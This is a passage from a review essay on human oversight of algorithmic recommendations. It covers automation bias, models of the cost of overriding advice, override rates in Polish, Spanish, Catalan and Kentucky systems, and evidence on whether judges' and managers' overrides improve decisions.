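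Jovchevski and colleagues don't apply the term "automation bias" to someone whose workload made checking unrealistic. One example is Lavender, a system that proposed targets to Israeli military analysts, who reportedly spent only seconds on some of them. If the analysts had no time to check, Jovchevski and colleagues argue, the wrongful deaths resulted from misuse of the system and not from automation bias. Likewise, a manager who gives Ines thirty files a day can't fairly blame her errors on automation bias.

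### Conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for a person who supervises a system to reduce its risks. The person needs causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They also need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation and the possible responses, and self-control, which is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

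| Capacity to refuse | Closest condition in Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Grounds for doubt | Epistemic access |
| Authority | Causal power |
| Time and an available alternative | Epistemic access, and causal power if the option disappears too fast to use |
| Protection from penalty | No direct equivalent, though fear of having to justify an override can undermine fitting intentions |
| Effect | Causal power |
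| No equivalent | Self-control, and fitting intentions in general |

The largest difference concerns penalties. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that doesn't work, from an option that is real but unattractive. By this distinction, Ines still has causal power even if she would lose her contract for overriding. They recognise that people who must file a report after every override may leave a wrong output alone because they can't think of a good explanation for changing it. But they class this as a possible problem with the person's intentions, which places the fault in Ines even though her manager created it. Listing protection separately makes it clearer who has to fix the problem.

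Conflicting duties can have a similar effect. In one of their examples, a recruiter must guard against unfair rankings and invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the recruiter can't do both.

Their conditions also cover whether a person will use the capacity to refuse, and use it well, which the five parts leave out. Ines could have the full capacity to refuse but be too tired to use it, or not care. Someone with racist views who oversees university admissions could override recommendations in ways that make the results worse. Designers can't prevent bad intentions, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper based on co-design workshops, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

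Sterz and colleagues claim that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so on their account effective oversight is responsibility plus fitting intentions. On a literal reading, Marsh, the doctor who deleted her hospital's note unread, is then not responsible, unless one traces her responsibility back to the deletion. Sterz and colleagues also accept that effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough in a given job.

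Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman take a related approach in *Design for operator contestability*, published in *AI and Ethics* in 2025. They use "operator contestability" to mean that the people who oversee a system have the control they need to answer for its decisions. They argue that designers have a duty to provide it, partly by building in "defeaters", a term from the theory of knowledge for information that undermines a belief. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the system is unreliable in this case, such as a warning that last year's hours are misleading where agencies lack staff. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong, such as what Ines saw on her visit. With only the warning, she would have reason to distrust the 8 hours but would not know what number to replace them with.

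Operator contestability also requires the authority and mental capacity to act on such information, so it covers the first two parts of the capacity to refuse well and some of the third. Only the employer can promise Ines that she won't lose her contract for heeding a warning that a designer adds to the screen.

### When advice becomes the default

A recommendation can change what someone does without changing what they believe. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this using a judge who either jails a defendant, which is the safe option, or releases him, which is the risky one. Let *J* be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved well, and *R* the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend or miss court. A judge who cares only about these costs releases the defendant if the chance of a bad outcome is no higher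 than

*J* / (*J* + *R*).

Now software advises the judge to jail him. This gives her information about the risk, which is its purpose. But she may also face an extra personal cost, *D*, if she releases him against the advice and it goes badly. She now releases him only if the chance of a bad outcome is no higher than

*J* / (*J* + *R* + *D*).

If *J* and *R* are both 100 and *D* is 40, the limit falls from 0.5 to about 0.42. If the software advises jail, the judge will jail a defendant whose risk she puts at 0.45, although she would have released him at the same estimate without that advice.

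The extra loss may come from an audit, public criticism or, for a doctor, a malpractice suit. It can also be purely psychological. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that their model follows if a person measures losses relative to the recommended action. Someone who feels such losses 1.4 times as strongly as gains would act as if *D* were 40, even if no employer punished anyone. Protecting people from penalties can't remove this psychological part of the loss.

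A judge who follows software's advice too closely wastes information that only she has. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with an example in which the judge and the software each get a different random number between 0 and 1, and releasing the defendant turns out badly if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If wrongly jailing and wrongly releasing someone are equally bad, a judge working alone decides wrongly in 25 per cent of cases. This falls to 12.5 per cent if the software advises jail when its number is above a half and release when it is below. But if the judge is so afraid of a bad release that she never goes against advice to jail, the rate rises to about 19 per cent, and half the benefit of the advice is lost. They also prove that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none. This can happen when the software has much less information than the person and the penalty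 for disagreeing is high.

When a judge is afraid to go against a particular recommendation, one remedy is for the software to give it less often. Another is to give no recommendation when the software's prediction is uncertain. In the example, adding a third message, "don't know", for the middle third of the software's numbers reduces errors to about 8 per cent even for a judge with no fear of disagreeing. A fearful judge can gain more, because in those cases there is no recommendation to go against. When the software normally shows a full risk score, hiding the middling scores removes information, which would only make a fearless judge's decisions worse. But McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding a narrow band of scores can still improve a fearful judge's decisions overall.

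Withholding advice when the software is uncertain is a less promising remedy for a misspecified objective. The home care software may be quite certain about the 8 hours because it predicts last year's hours well. McLaughlin and Spiess's main model also assumes that the designer and the decision-maker agree on how bad each mistake is. They note that if the two disagree, following the recommendations more closely may improve decisions by the designer's standard. If that standard is wrong, closer adherence does more harm.

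### How much doubt is enough?

The same kind of reasoning applies to any recommendation. Suppose that following a wrong recommendation and overriding a right one each cause a loss of 100, and let *q* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong. The expected loss is 100*q* from following it and 100(1 − *q*) from overriding it, so overriding is better when *q* is above 0.5.

If Ines also faces a personal penalty of 40 for any override, right or wrong, her expected cost of overriding is 100(1 − *q*) + 40. This is less than the expected cost of following, 100*q*, only when *q* is above 0.7. Between 0.5 and 0.7, she will follow recommendations that she believes are probably wrong. At 0.6, for example, following has an expected cost of 60, while overriding has an expected cost of 40 without the penalty and 80 with it.

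McLaughlin and Spiess treat a flat penalty like this as a variant of their model. In the main version, the person is penalized only for overrides that turn out to be mistakes, and the same penalty of 40 would raise the threshold to about 0.58. A flat penalty above 100 would also make Ines follow a recommendation that she knew for certain was wrong, which a penalty for mistakes alone would never do.

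The county might try to balance the penalty by also sanctioning caseworkers who follow wrong recommendations. A sanction of 40 raises the expected loss from following to 140*q*, which lowers the threshold to 140/240, or about 0.58.

| Penalty for any override | Sanction for following a wrong recommendation | Override when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.70 |
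| 40 | 40 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.50 |

The sanction has to be twice the penalty to bring the threshold back to 0.5, because at that threshold Ines would incur the penalty every time she overrode a recommendation but the sanction only half the times she followed one. Removing the penalty would also bring the threshold back to 0.5, without the need for a sanction.

Sanctions change how sure Ines needs to be before she overrides a recommendation, without making her any better informed. If nobody has told her what the software predicts, she might put the chance of an error in the man's case at 0.05. With the penalty of 40 in place, only a sanction of more than 2,600 would make her override. She would then override every other recommendation that she thought equally likely to be wrong, and if her estimates were accurate, 19 in 20 of those overrides would be mistakes.

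A sanction also cannot give her authority. If only her supervisor can change the figure, the sanction punishes her for an error she cannot correct. If she can change it but the budget office will reverse the change, the man gets the same care whatever she does, and her only reason to refuse is to protect herself. With a penalty of 40 and a sanction of 80, she would refuse whenever she thought an error more likely than not. The county would record many overrides that helped no client.

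Someone also has to find out that the recommendation was wrong, and some errors are much easier to see than others. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a judge who jails a harmless defendant may face no scrutiny, because nobody observes what the defendant would have done if released. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see it. Equal official penalties for the two errors would therefore still push judges towards jailing people.

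### Conflicting objectives

Employees may also want something different from what the software's designer wants. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, ask how far a designer can steer someone's decisions through recommendations alone. One of their examples is a loan manager who underrates high chances of repayment. When the software reports a 0.8 chance, he acts as if it were 0.67. A designer who has learned this from his past decisions can have the software report 0.94 instead. The manager then acts as if the chance were 0.8, so although he makes the final decision, it is the one the designer intended.

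Xu and Dean find two limits to the designer's control over a person's decisions. One is the range of decisions the person is willing to make. If a judge will consider only harsh sentences for a certain crime, no recommendation will produce a lenient one. The other applies when people realise that someone is steering them. The loan manager corrects for the exaggeration, the designer exaggerates differently to compensate, and the manager corrects again. When each side's strategy is the best response to the other's, the software can convey only a rough range, such as "between 0.6 and 0.8". The further apart the two objectives are, the less detail it can convey. In the extreme case, it gives the same message about everyone, and the manager ignores it.

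Under the second limit, a system with a bad objective would lose its influence only if the person knew that the objectives differed, and Ines doesn't know. Her case may not involve manipulation, because the developer may sincerely believe that last year's hours measure need. Xu and Dean leave open how anyone would detect the steering. They also assume that the software has all the information the person has, as well as the true state of each case. That assumption doesn't hold for a caseworker who visits her clients. Resistance also has a drawback, because a manager who learns to discount the software loses its accurate information along with the slant.

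They warn that a designer could use a supposed decision aid to get the decisions it wants while the judge remains accountable for them, which they call "accountability laundering". The judge might have the authority and time to refuse, and no fear of punishment, but still see no reason to refuse because she doesn't know that the aid serves the designer's goals.

### Feeling responsible and being responsible

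In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) used a simulated delivery drone to test whether people who keep some choice feel responsible for what they choose. They recruited 280 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. In each flight a problem arose, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

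An AI system supposedly helped participants by ruling out unsafe actions. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six actions, four, two or only one. The researchers simulated the AI and made it perfectly accurate, so a correct action was always available in the first nine drone flights. They rigged the tenth flight so that the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

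People with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The paper's abstract reports the same result for the AI's responsibility, but its detailed results report a difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

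The one-action group also made the most accurate decisions. Offering two actions instead of six didn't significantly improve accuracy, so in this task the AI's help improved performance only when it offered a single action. People in the one-action group could reject that action but had no other to take instead, and they rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that people rarely rejected every action because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

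The participants were not experts, no real drone was at risk, and the crash had no consequences for them. The questionnaire asked about the participant, the system and the developer but not about the employer or the organisation using the drone. The one-action group had also made fewer mistakes in the earlier flights, so some of its members may have felt less responsible because they had crashed fewer drones, and not only because they had less choice.

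Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice. But in the final flight every action led to a crash, so nobody had a meaningful choice. Participants with six actions still felt more responsible for the crash than participants with one. Their feeling of responsibility seems to have depended on how much choice they appeared to have. Whether they were actually responsible depends on what they knew and what they could have changed.

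The difference matters because apparent choice is easy to provide, and Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices. The county could, for example, give Ines a menu of three figures, all far below 20 hours, and she might well blame herself if the man then had a fall.

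## How often do people override recommendations, and what holds them back?

Ines, the caseworker with thirty files, is a made-up example, but some governments have counted how often real staff in her position override a score. Staff in three European systems rarely did, while judges in Kentucky did about half the time, although both groups could override with very little effort.

### Counting the overrides

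Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. GISWatch, a yearly report on digital rights, explains that staff interviewed each person at a computer, the software scored each answer from 0 to 8, and the total determined what help the person could apply for. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work came with 22 preset answers, according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, which left little room for unusual circumstances. A third of unemployed people were placed in the third profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, a report on the scheme's abolition, says that this profile reduced people's chances of getting help, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in it.

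Staff could change the profile, but they accepted it in 99.4 per cent of cases. The figure originally comes from a report by Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, which used statistics from 100 labour offices as well as interviews with officials and unemployed people.

Staff who accepted the profiles did not necessarily think they were right. AlgorithmWatch also cites the government's own evaluation, in which 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Job centres, not individual clerks, answered that survey, so the two sets of figures don't describe exactly the same people, but many staff must still have been accepting the output of a tool that their own office considered useless. Accounts from the time mention a belief that the computer was objective, but also lack of time and fear of supervisors'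 reactions, which have nothing to do with trusting the advice.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the profiling scheme in the Constitutional Court, arguing that parliament should have decided which data to use, rather than the government. The court agreed in 2018, and the government abandoned profiling the following year. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies between the law and the algorithm that was supposed to implement it.

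Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will do so again. An officer fills in a form, the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, and each level carries compulsory protection measures. According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), officers keep the software's risk level in 95 per cent of cases.

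The finding that officers left 95 per cent of VioGén's scores unchanged comes from a 2014 study. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had no access to VioGén's data and took the figure from that study, but *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) attributes it to the Eticas audit. Eticas at one point gives it as 95 per cent of *officers*, which is a different claim, since the overall rate would also be 95 per cent if every officer changed one score in twenty. Spanish officials gave a similar figure to the New York Times, whose investigation appears in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may well have remained accurate, but it is usually quoted without the number of assessments behind it.

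Officers may raise the computed level but not lower it. The remaining 5 per cent therefore includes only officers who thought a woman was in more danger than the software calculated. Officers who thought she was in less danger could not record it, except perhaps by answering the form differently. The Spanish Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025 and introduced a new version called VioGén-2, keeps this rule. It also lets officers redo the initial form as often as necessary before it becomes final, within 72 hours, so some disagreement may never show up as an override. Sanz Gallardo thinks the reform gives officers more room for judgement. That may be true of the interviews, where the new system collects more context, but the rule for changing a score has not changed.

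Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The professionals who assess the prisoner can depart from the risk level it computes. According to press reports in 2021, they did so in about 3 per cent of cases, though this figure is rough.

A Kentucky law of June 2011 recommended that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without money bail, a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk". Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that about 31 per cent of these defendants avoided money bail before the law and that the recommendation raised this share by roughly 15 percentage points, to about 46 per cent. Judges must therefore have gone against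 the recommendation in about half of the cases to which it applied.

| System | Who may depart from the score | Share of cases in which they did | What the figure covers | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Staff | 0.6% | A report using statistics from 100 labour offices | Abandoned in 2019 |
| VioGén, Spain | Police, upwards only | About 5% | A 2014 study; officials gave a similar figure in 2024 | New protocol since June 2025, same rule |
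| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Prison professionals | About 3% | Press reports from 2021 | In use since 2009 |
| Kentucky bail | Judges, with a brief reason | About half | Low- and moderate-risk cases, June 2011 to June 2013 | The state replaced the score in July 2013 |

### What an override rate leaves out

Offices with the same override rate can differ in how well their staff catch wrong recommendations. Suppose three offices each override 50 out of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 5 per cent. In the first, 50 recommendations were wrong and staff caught them all. In the second, 300 were wrong and staff caught 50. In the third, 50 were wrong, but staff caught only 3 of them and changed 47 that had been right. Telling these offices apart would require separate override rates for right and wrong recommendations, which hardly any agency collects.

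The override rate also depends on how far the recommendations depart from what people would have done without them. In Kentucky, 90 per cent of cases had low or moderate scores and so qualified for release without money bail, but judges had been granting it in only 32 per cent of cases. Scores ran from 0 to 24, and the recommendation covered everyone below 14. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched the judges' existing habits. If the legislature had chosen 4, judges would probably have overridden far fewer recommendations, even with the same opinion of the software.

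People can also easily misread this kind of evidence in the other direction, by taking the Spanish killings as proof that officers should have overridden VioGén much more often. According to The Star, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. That is more than half, a terrible result for women who had gone to the police. (Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 of 247, which mixes up the two totals.)

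But Eticas reports that 87 per cent of active cases in 2021 were at the two lowest levels. If the scores had been worthless, about 87 per cent of the victims should have come from those levels too, but 56 per cent did. The comparison is rough because the periods don't match, but it suggests that the scores contained real information and still missed many of the worst cases. The 95 per cent acceptance rate therefore doesn't show whether officers were right to accept nearly all of the scores.

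A change in the override rate can be more informative than the rate itself. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied even more on the level the software computed when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. The software had not become more accurate, so officers probably relied on it more because they had less time to question it.

### A recommendation as cover

Albright's study of Kentucky is the best evidence on why a recommendation changes what people do, because judges could hear defendants' risk levels even before recommendations were introduced. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee phoned a judge to describe the case, and the judge decided on bail in a few minutes. Before June 2011, the employee could mention the risk level but did not have to. After that, the employee had to mention it, and low and moderate levels, but not high ones,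 came with a recommendation to release without money bail. The method of calculating the risk score stayed the same.

If a recommendation only informs judges about risk, this one should not have affected judges who already knew the risk level. Albright tested this on about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, excluding offences for which the same law had changed the rules on arrest. She first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, or about half, for low- and moderate-risk defendants and hardly changed for high-risk ones.

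She also compared defendants just above and below the cut-off, who were almost equally risky. Even before the law took effect, defendants who scored 13 were more likely to be released than those who scored 14, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, this advantage grew by 6.2 percentage points. The release rate for those who scored 14 was 16 per cent.

Some of that increase may have come from judges who had not been hearing risk levels before. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the levels by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. She concluded that they had used them in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she found that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off. She also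 looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors at all. Judges could see without the label that these defendants were low risk, yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. In her model, judges are blamed mainly for releases that go wrong. Suppose that setting money bail brings a judge 5 units of blame on average, through complaints about a crowded jail, and a release that goes wrong brings her 40. She will release a defendant only if the chance of trouble is below 5/40, or 12.5 per cent. If she can say that she followed the state's recommendation, a bad release might bring her only 25 units, which raises the limit to 20 per cent. She would now release a defendant whose risk she puts at 15 per cent, although her opinion of him has not changed.

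In the previous section's model, a recommendation increases the penalty for going against it, while in Albright's it reduces the penalty for following it. Both effects can occur at once. Albright mentions New York judges who told courtrooms that the law had forced them to release people, and a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a low bail that did not fit the risk assessment. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of judicial elections, provides similar evidence. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and defendants' misconduct barely changed.

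The Kentucky results fit this account but don't prove it. The recommendation came from a statute, so some judges may have been doing what they thought the legislature wanted. Judges also had to give a reason for overriding, which made agreeing slightly easier, even though the reason could be two words on the phone. Albright's data can't separate these explanations from fear of blame, but they do show that a recommendation can change a decision without giving the judge any new information about the defendant.

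This is a problem when the objective is misspecified, because a person can point to a recommendation after a bad outcome whether or not its target was the right one. A doctor who followed the cost-based ranking would have had as much protection from blame as one who followed a good measure of illness.

### Judges with other aims

Virginia introduced risk scores into the sentencing of nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s, largely to identify low-risk people whom judges could keep out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the scores. In the 2019 version of the paper, they report longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores. But they did not detect a gain in public safety or a fall in imprisonment.

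One reason is that judges departed from the recommendations in a consistent way. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the risk score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less culpable, and Virginia's judges continued to be lenient with young defendants. They may have known that a 20-year-old was likely to reoffend and still thought he deserved a shorter sentence. For such a judge, the score has the wrong objective, because it predicts only reoffending and a sentence should also reflect blame.

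An override can therefore come from a disagreement about the goal rather than a failure to understand the prediction, so better predictions would not have persuaded these judges.

The influence of a score can fade too. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The Intercept (2020) describes a 13-point jump in releases without bail in the months after Kentucky's law took effect, but earlier research by Stevenson found that judges then gradually returned to their old habits.

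A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) covers both states and concludes that the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration. This can be reconciled with Albright's large effect, because some defendants who avoided money bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home. The brief also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations, so an average override rate of one half may describe very few of them.

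The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a study of judges who resisted a risk tool, complains that researchers tend to assume, without evidence, that people rely on such tools uncritically. The court evidence supports that complaint. Judges have more independence than a Polish job-centre clerk, and Kentucky's judges could refuse in a few words. It is hard to say how much these differences explain the gap between override rates of half and 0.6 per cent, because the tasks and recommendations also differed.

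### Following bad advice, and rejecting good advice

In real institutions it is hard to tell whether people follow a recommendation because they trust it, fear a manager or lack time. Experiments can remove some of those pressures. Qazi and colleagues did so in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice, while the researchers planted errors in the other group's advice on three cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent.

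The errors in the advice misled these doctors even though no manager would have punished them for disagreeing and they had been taught about the technology's limits. The trial had no group working without advice, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Experience helps people resist wrong recommendations, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 20 per cent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 per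 cent and the most experienced 46 per cent.

Other experiments have found the opposite tendency. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and let them choose whether their payment would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that members of the public gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced national security forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight, which made them less accurate.

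These results conflict less than their titles suggest. People tend to show aversion when they have seen the software fail, feel confident in their own expertise, or have to choose in advance between the software and a human. They tend to show automation bias when the advice arrives in the middle of a task, checking it takes effort, and its mistakes are hard to see. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten good suggestions before the first bad one, and nobody told them when a suggestion had been wrong, whereas Dietvorst's participants received feedback on the model's errors. The same person could plausibly reject one tool after seeing it make a mistake and trust another whose mistakes they never discovered.

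### Why reliable systems get less scrutiny

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that people who supervise a usually reliable system tend to become complacent, rely on it too much or lose confidence in their own judgement. They call this the control problem. The problem is worst when a system is very good but not perfect, because people keep watching software that fails constantly and would have no need to watch software that never failed.

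Attention fades when errors are rare. If checking a recommendation takes ten minutes and one in five is wrong, a careful checker finds an error every 50 minutes on average. If one in 200 is wrong, the checker works for about 33 hours between errors. Most people will then start to skim, and a manager who counts finished files will probably encourage them. Their skills may also decline, since they rarely have to work out a case from scratch.

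Zerilli and colleagues would address this by changing the division of labour rather than by telling people to concentrate harder, which is a poor solution. They would give software whole parts of a task at which it is clearly better than people, and leave people the parts at which they are better. This works where the parts can be separated. It helps Ines less, because the county has automated the part that requires judgement, which is deciding how many hours a man needs.

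People judge a system's reliability from the failures they see, and vendors measure it against the target they chose. The cost model would have done well by both standards. So people can trust a system enough to stop checking it even though it is pursuing the wrong goal.

### Are misspecified objectives harder to catch?

There are good reasons to expect people to miss a wrong objective. Algorithm aversion starts with a visible mistake, and a wrong objective may not produce one. Later feedback can also have the same fault. If the county checks the 8 hours of home care against the hours that similar clients actually received, the figure will look right.

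Official labels make this worse when people can't see how an institution set them. Eticas reports that the developers of an earlier version of VioGén chose the cut-offs between risk levels partly to match the number of women at each level to the resources available for protecting them. The developers also tried to keep dangerous cases out of the lowest level. But an officer who sees "low" will naturally assume it describes how much danger the woman is in, and could not tell from any single case that resources had influenced the cut-offs.

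People can learn to recognize regular faults, however. A doctor who knows that the model underrates patients who struggle to reach a clinic knows which patients to check, but she can't be warned which patient a random error will affect. Staff sometimes notice faults without a warning, as call screeners at one American child-welfare agency seem to have done when a technical problem distorted the scores they used. The pneumonia model's error about asthma should be even easier to notice.

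The closest direct evidence comes from Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases. Some of the AI advice came from models deliberately built with a consistent fault, such as strongly favouring pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians working alone were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a normal model raised this by about 3 points, and advice from a faulty one lowered it by about 11. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the faulty model had relied on recovered only about 2 of those points, which could be due to chance.

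So professionals follow regular errors, and showing them the model's reasoning may not prevent this. But the experiment can't show whether regular or random errors are harder to catch, because each clinician saw only a few faulty recommendations, which gave them little chance to spot the pattern, and no group received the same number of errors at random. The clinicians could also see evidence against the wrong diagnosis. Patient B's chart looks ordinary, so it is probably a harder test, and the hospital study of the cost model provides the closest available evidence on it.

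## Do overrides lead to better decisions, and how can anyone tell?

To find out whether overrides improve decisions, researchers must compare how each decision turned out with an estimate of how it would have turned out if the person had followed the recommendation. Studies of bail, hiring and retail have tried this, and most of their results favour the software. But each study had to choose an outcome to measure, and a poor choice can make a good override look like a mistake.

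### Bail judges and their overrides

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall. The outcome studied was pretrial misconduct, meaning that a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested for a new offence before the case ended.

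A strict judge may see less misconduct than a lenient one because she releases fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 80 with the lowest scores. A judge who differed from the designers only in wanting more or fewer people in jail would have the same results as the algorithm.

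Some of those 80 were in jail, but nobody knows how they would have behaved outside. To estimate this, the researchers relied on the court assigning judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so that different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the defendants they released is close to the true rate for that whole group. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across all the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent.

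They estimate that misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69 per cent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though that estimate is rough, with a standard error of 14 points. The researchers also estimate that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if judges had released everyone. Among those the judges did release, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, so the people they jailed were, on average, less risky than the people they released.

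The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, so greater obedience doesn't explain their results. They seem to have differed in the extra facts they relied on. In a survey about setting money bail, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, calls the evidence about the better judges suggestive because the study had only 62 judges.

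These judges had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the algorithm's data. They usually decided from the written report before the video hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The study also counted people who couldn't pay their bail as detained, so a judge's record depended partly on which defendants could pay. Judges who talk with defendants at more length might make better decisions, or they might just react to more irrelevant details.

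Fixing the release rate also leaves open whether the algorithm recommends jail too often. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a randomised trial of another bail tool. The researchers compared judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations by assigning values to the possible outcomes. The preliminary data suggested that the recommendations may have been harsher than necessary. A judge could therefore improve on a tool by being more lenient overall, even if she were no better at ranking defendants by risk.

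### Hiring against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged but did not require hiring managers to consider the ratings. After a firm introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25 per cent longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

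The researchers then looked at how 445 managers used the test to make about 91,000 hires. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool was not hired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one was not hired. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6 to 7 per cent less time.

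If those managers had seen something good in the people they picked, those people should have stayed in the job longer than the applicants they passed over. Managers sometimes hired the passed-over applicants in a later month, which made a comparison possible. Compared with the reds chosen ahead of them, greens hired later stayed about 14 per cent longer and yellows about 12 per cent longer. Greens also stayed 4 per cent longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, but that estimate was imprecise.

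The study was observational, and the researchers couldn't see job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would appear to have ignored the test. The result held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Length of stay was a sensible outcome for these firms because half their workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. But the company selling the test advertised that it reduced turnover, so the study judged managers largely by what the test was meant to improve. To address this, Hoffman and colleagues also looked at output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of all hires. They found no sign that managers were giving up length of stay to get more productive people. Green applicants weren't noticeably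 more productive than red ones either. They caution that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs or jobs that involve teamwork.

### Two retail experiments with opposite results

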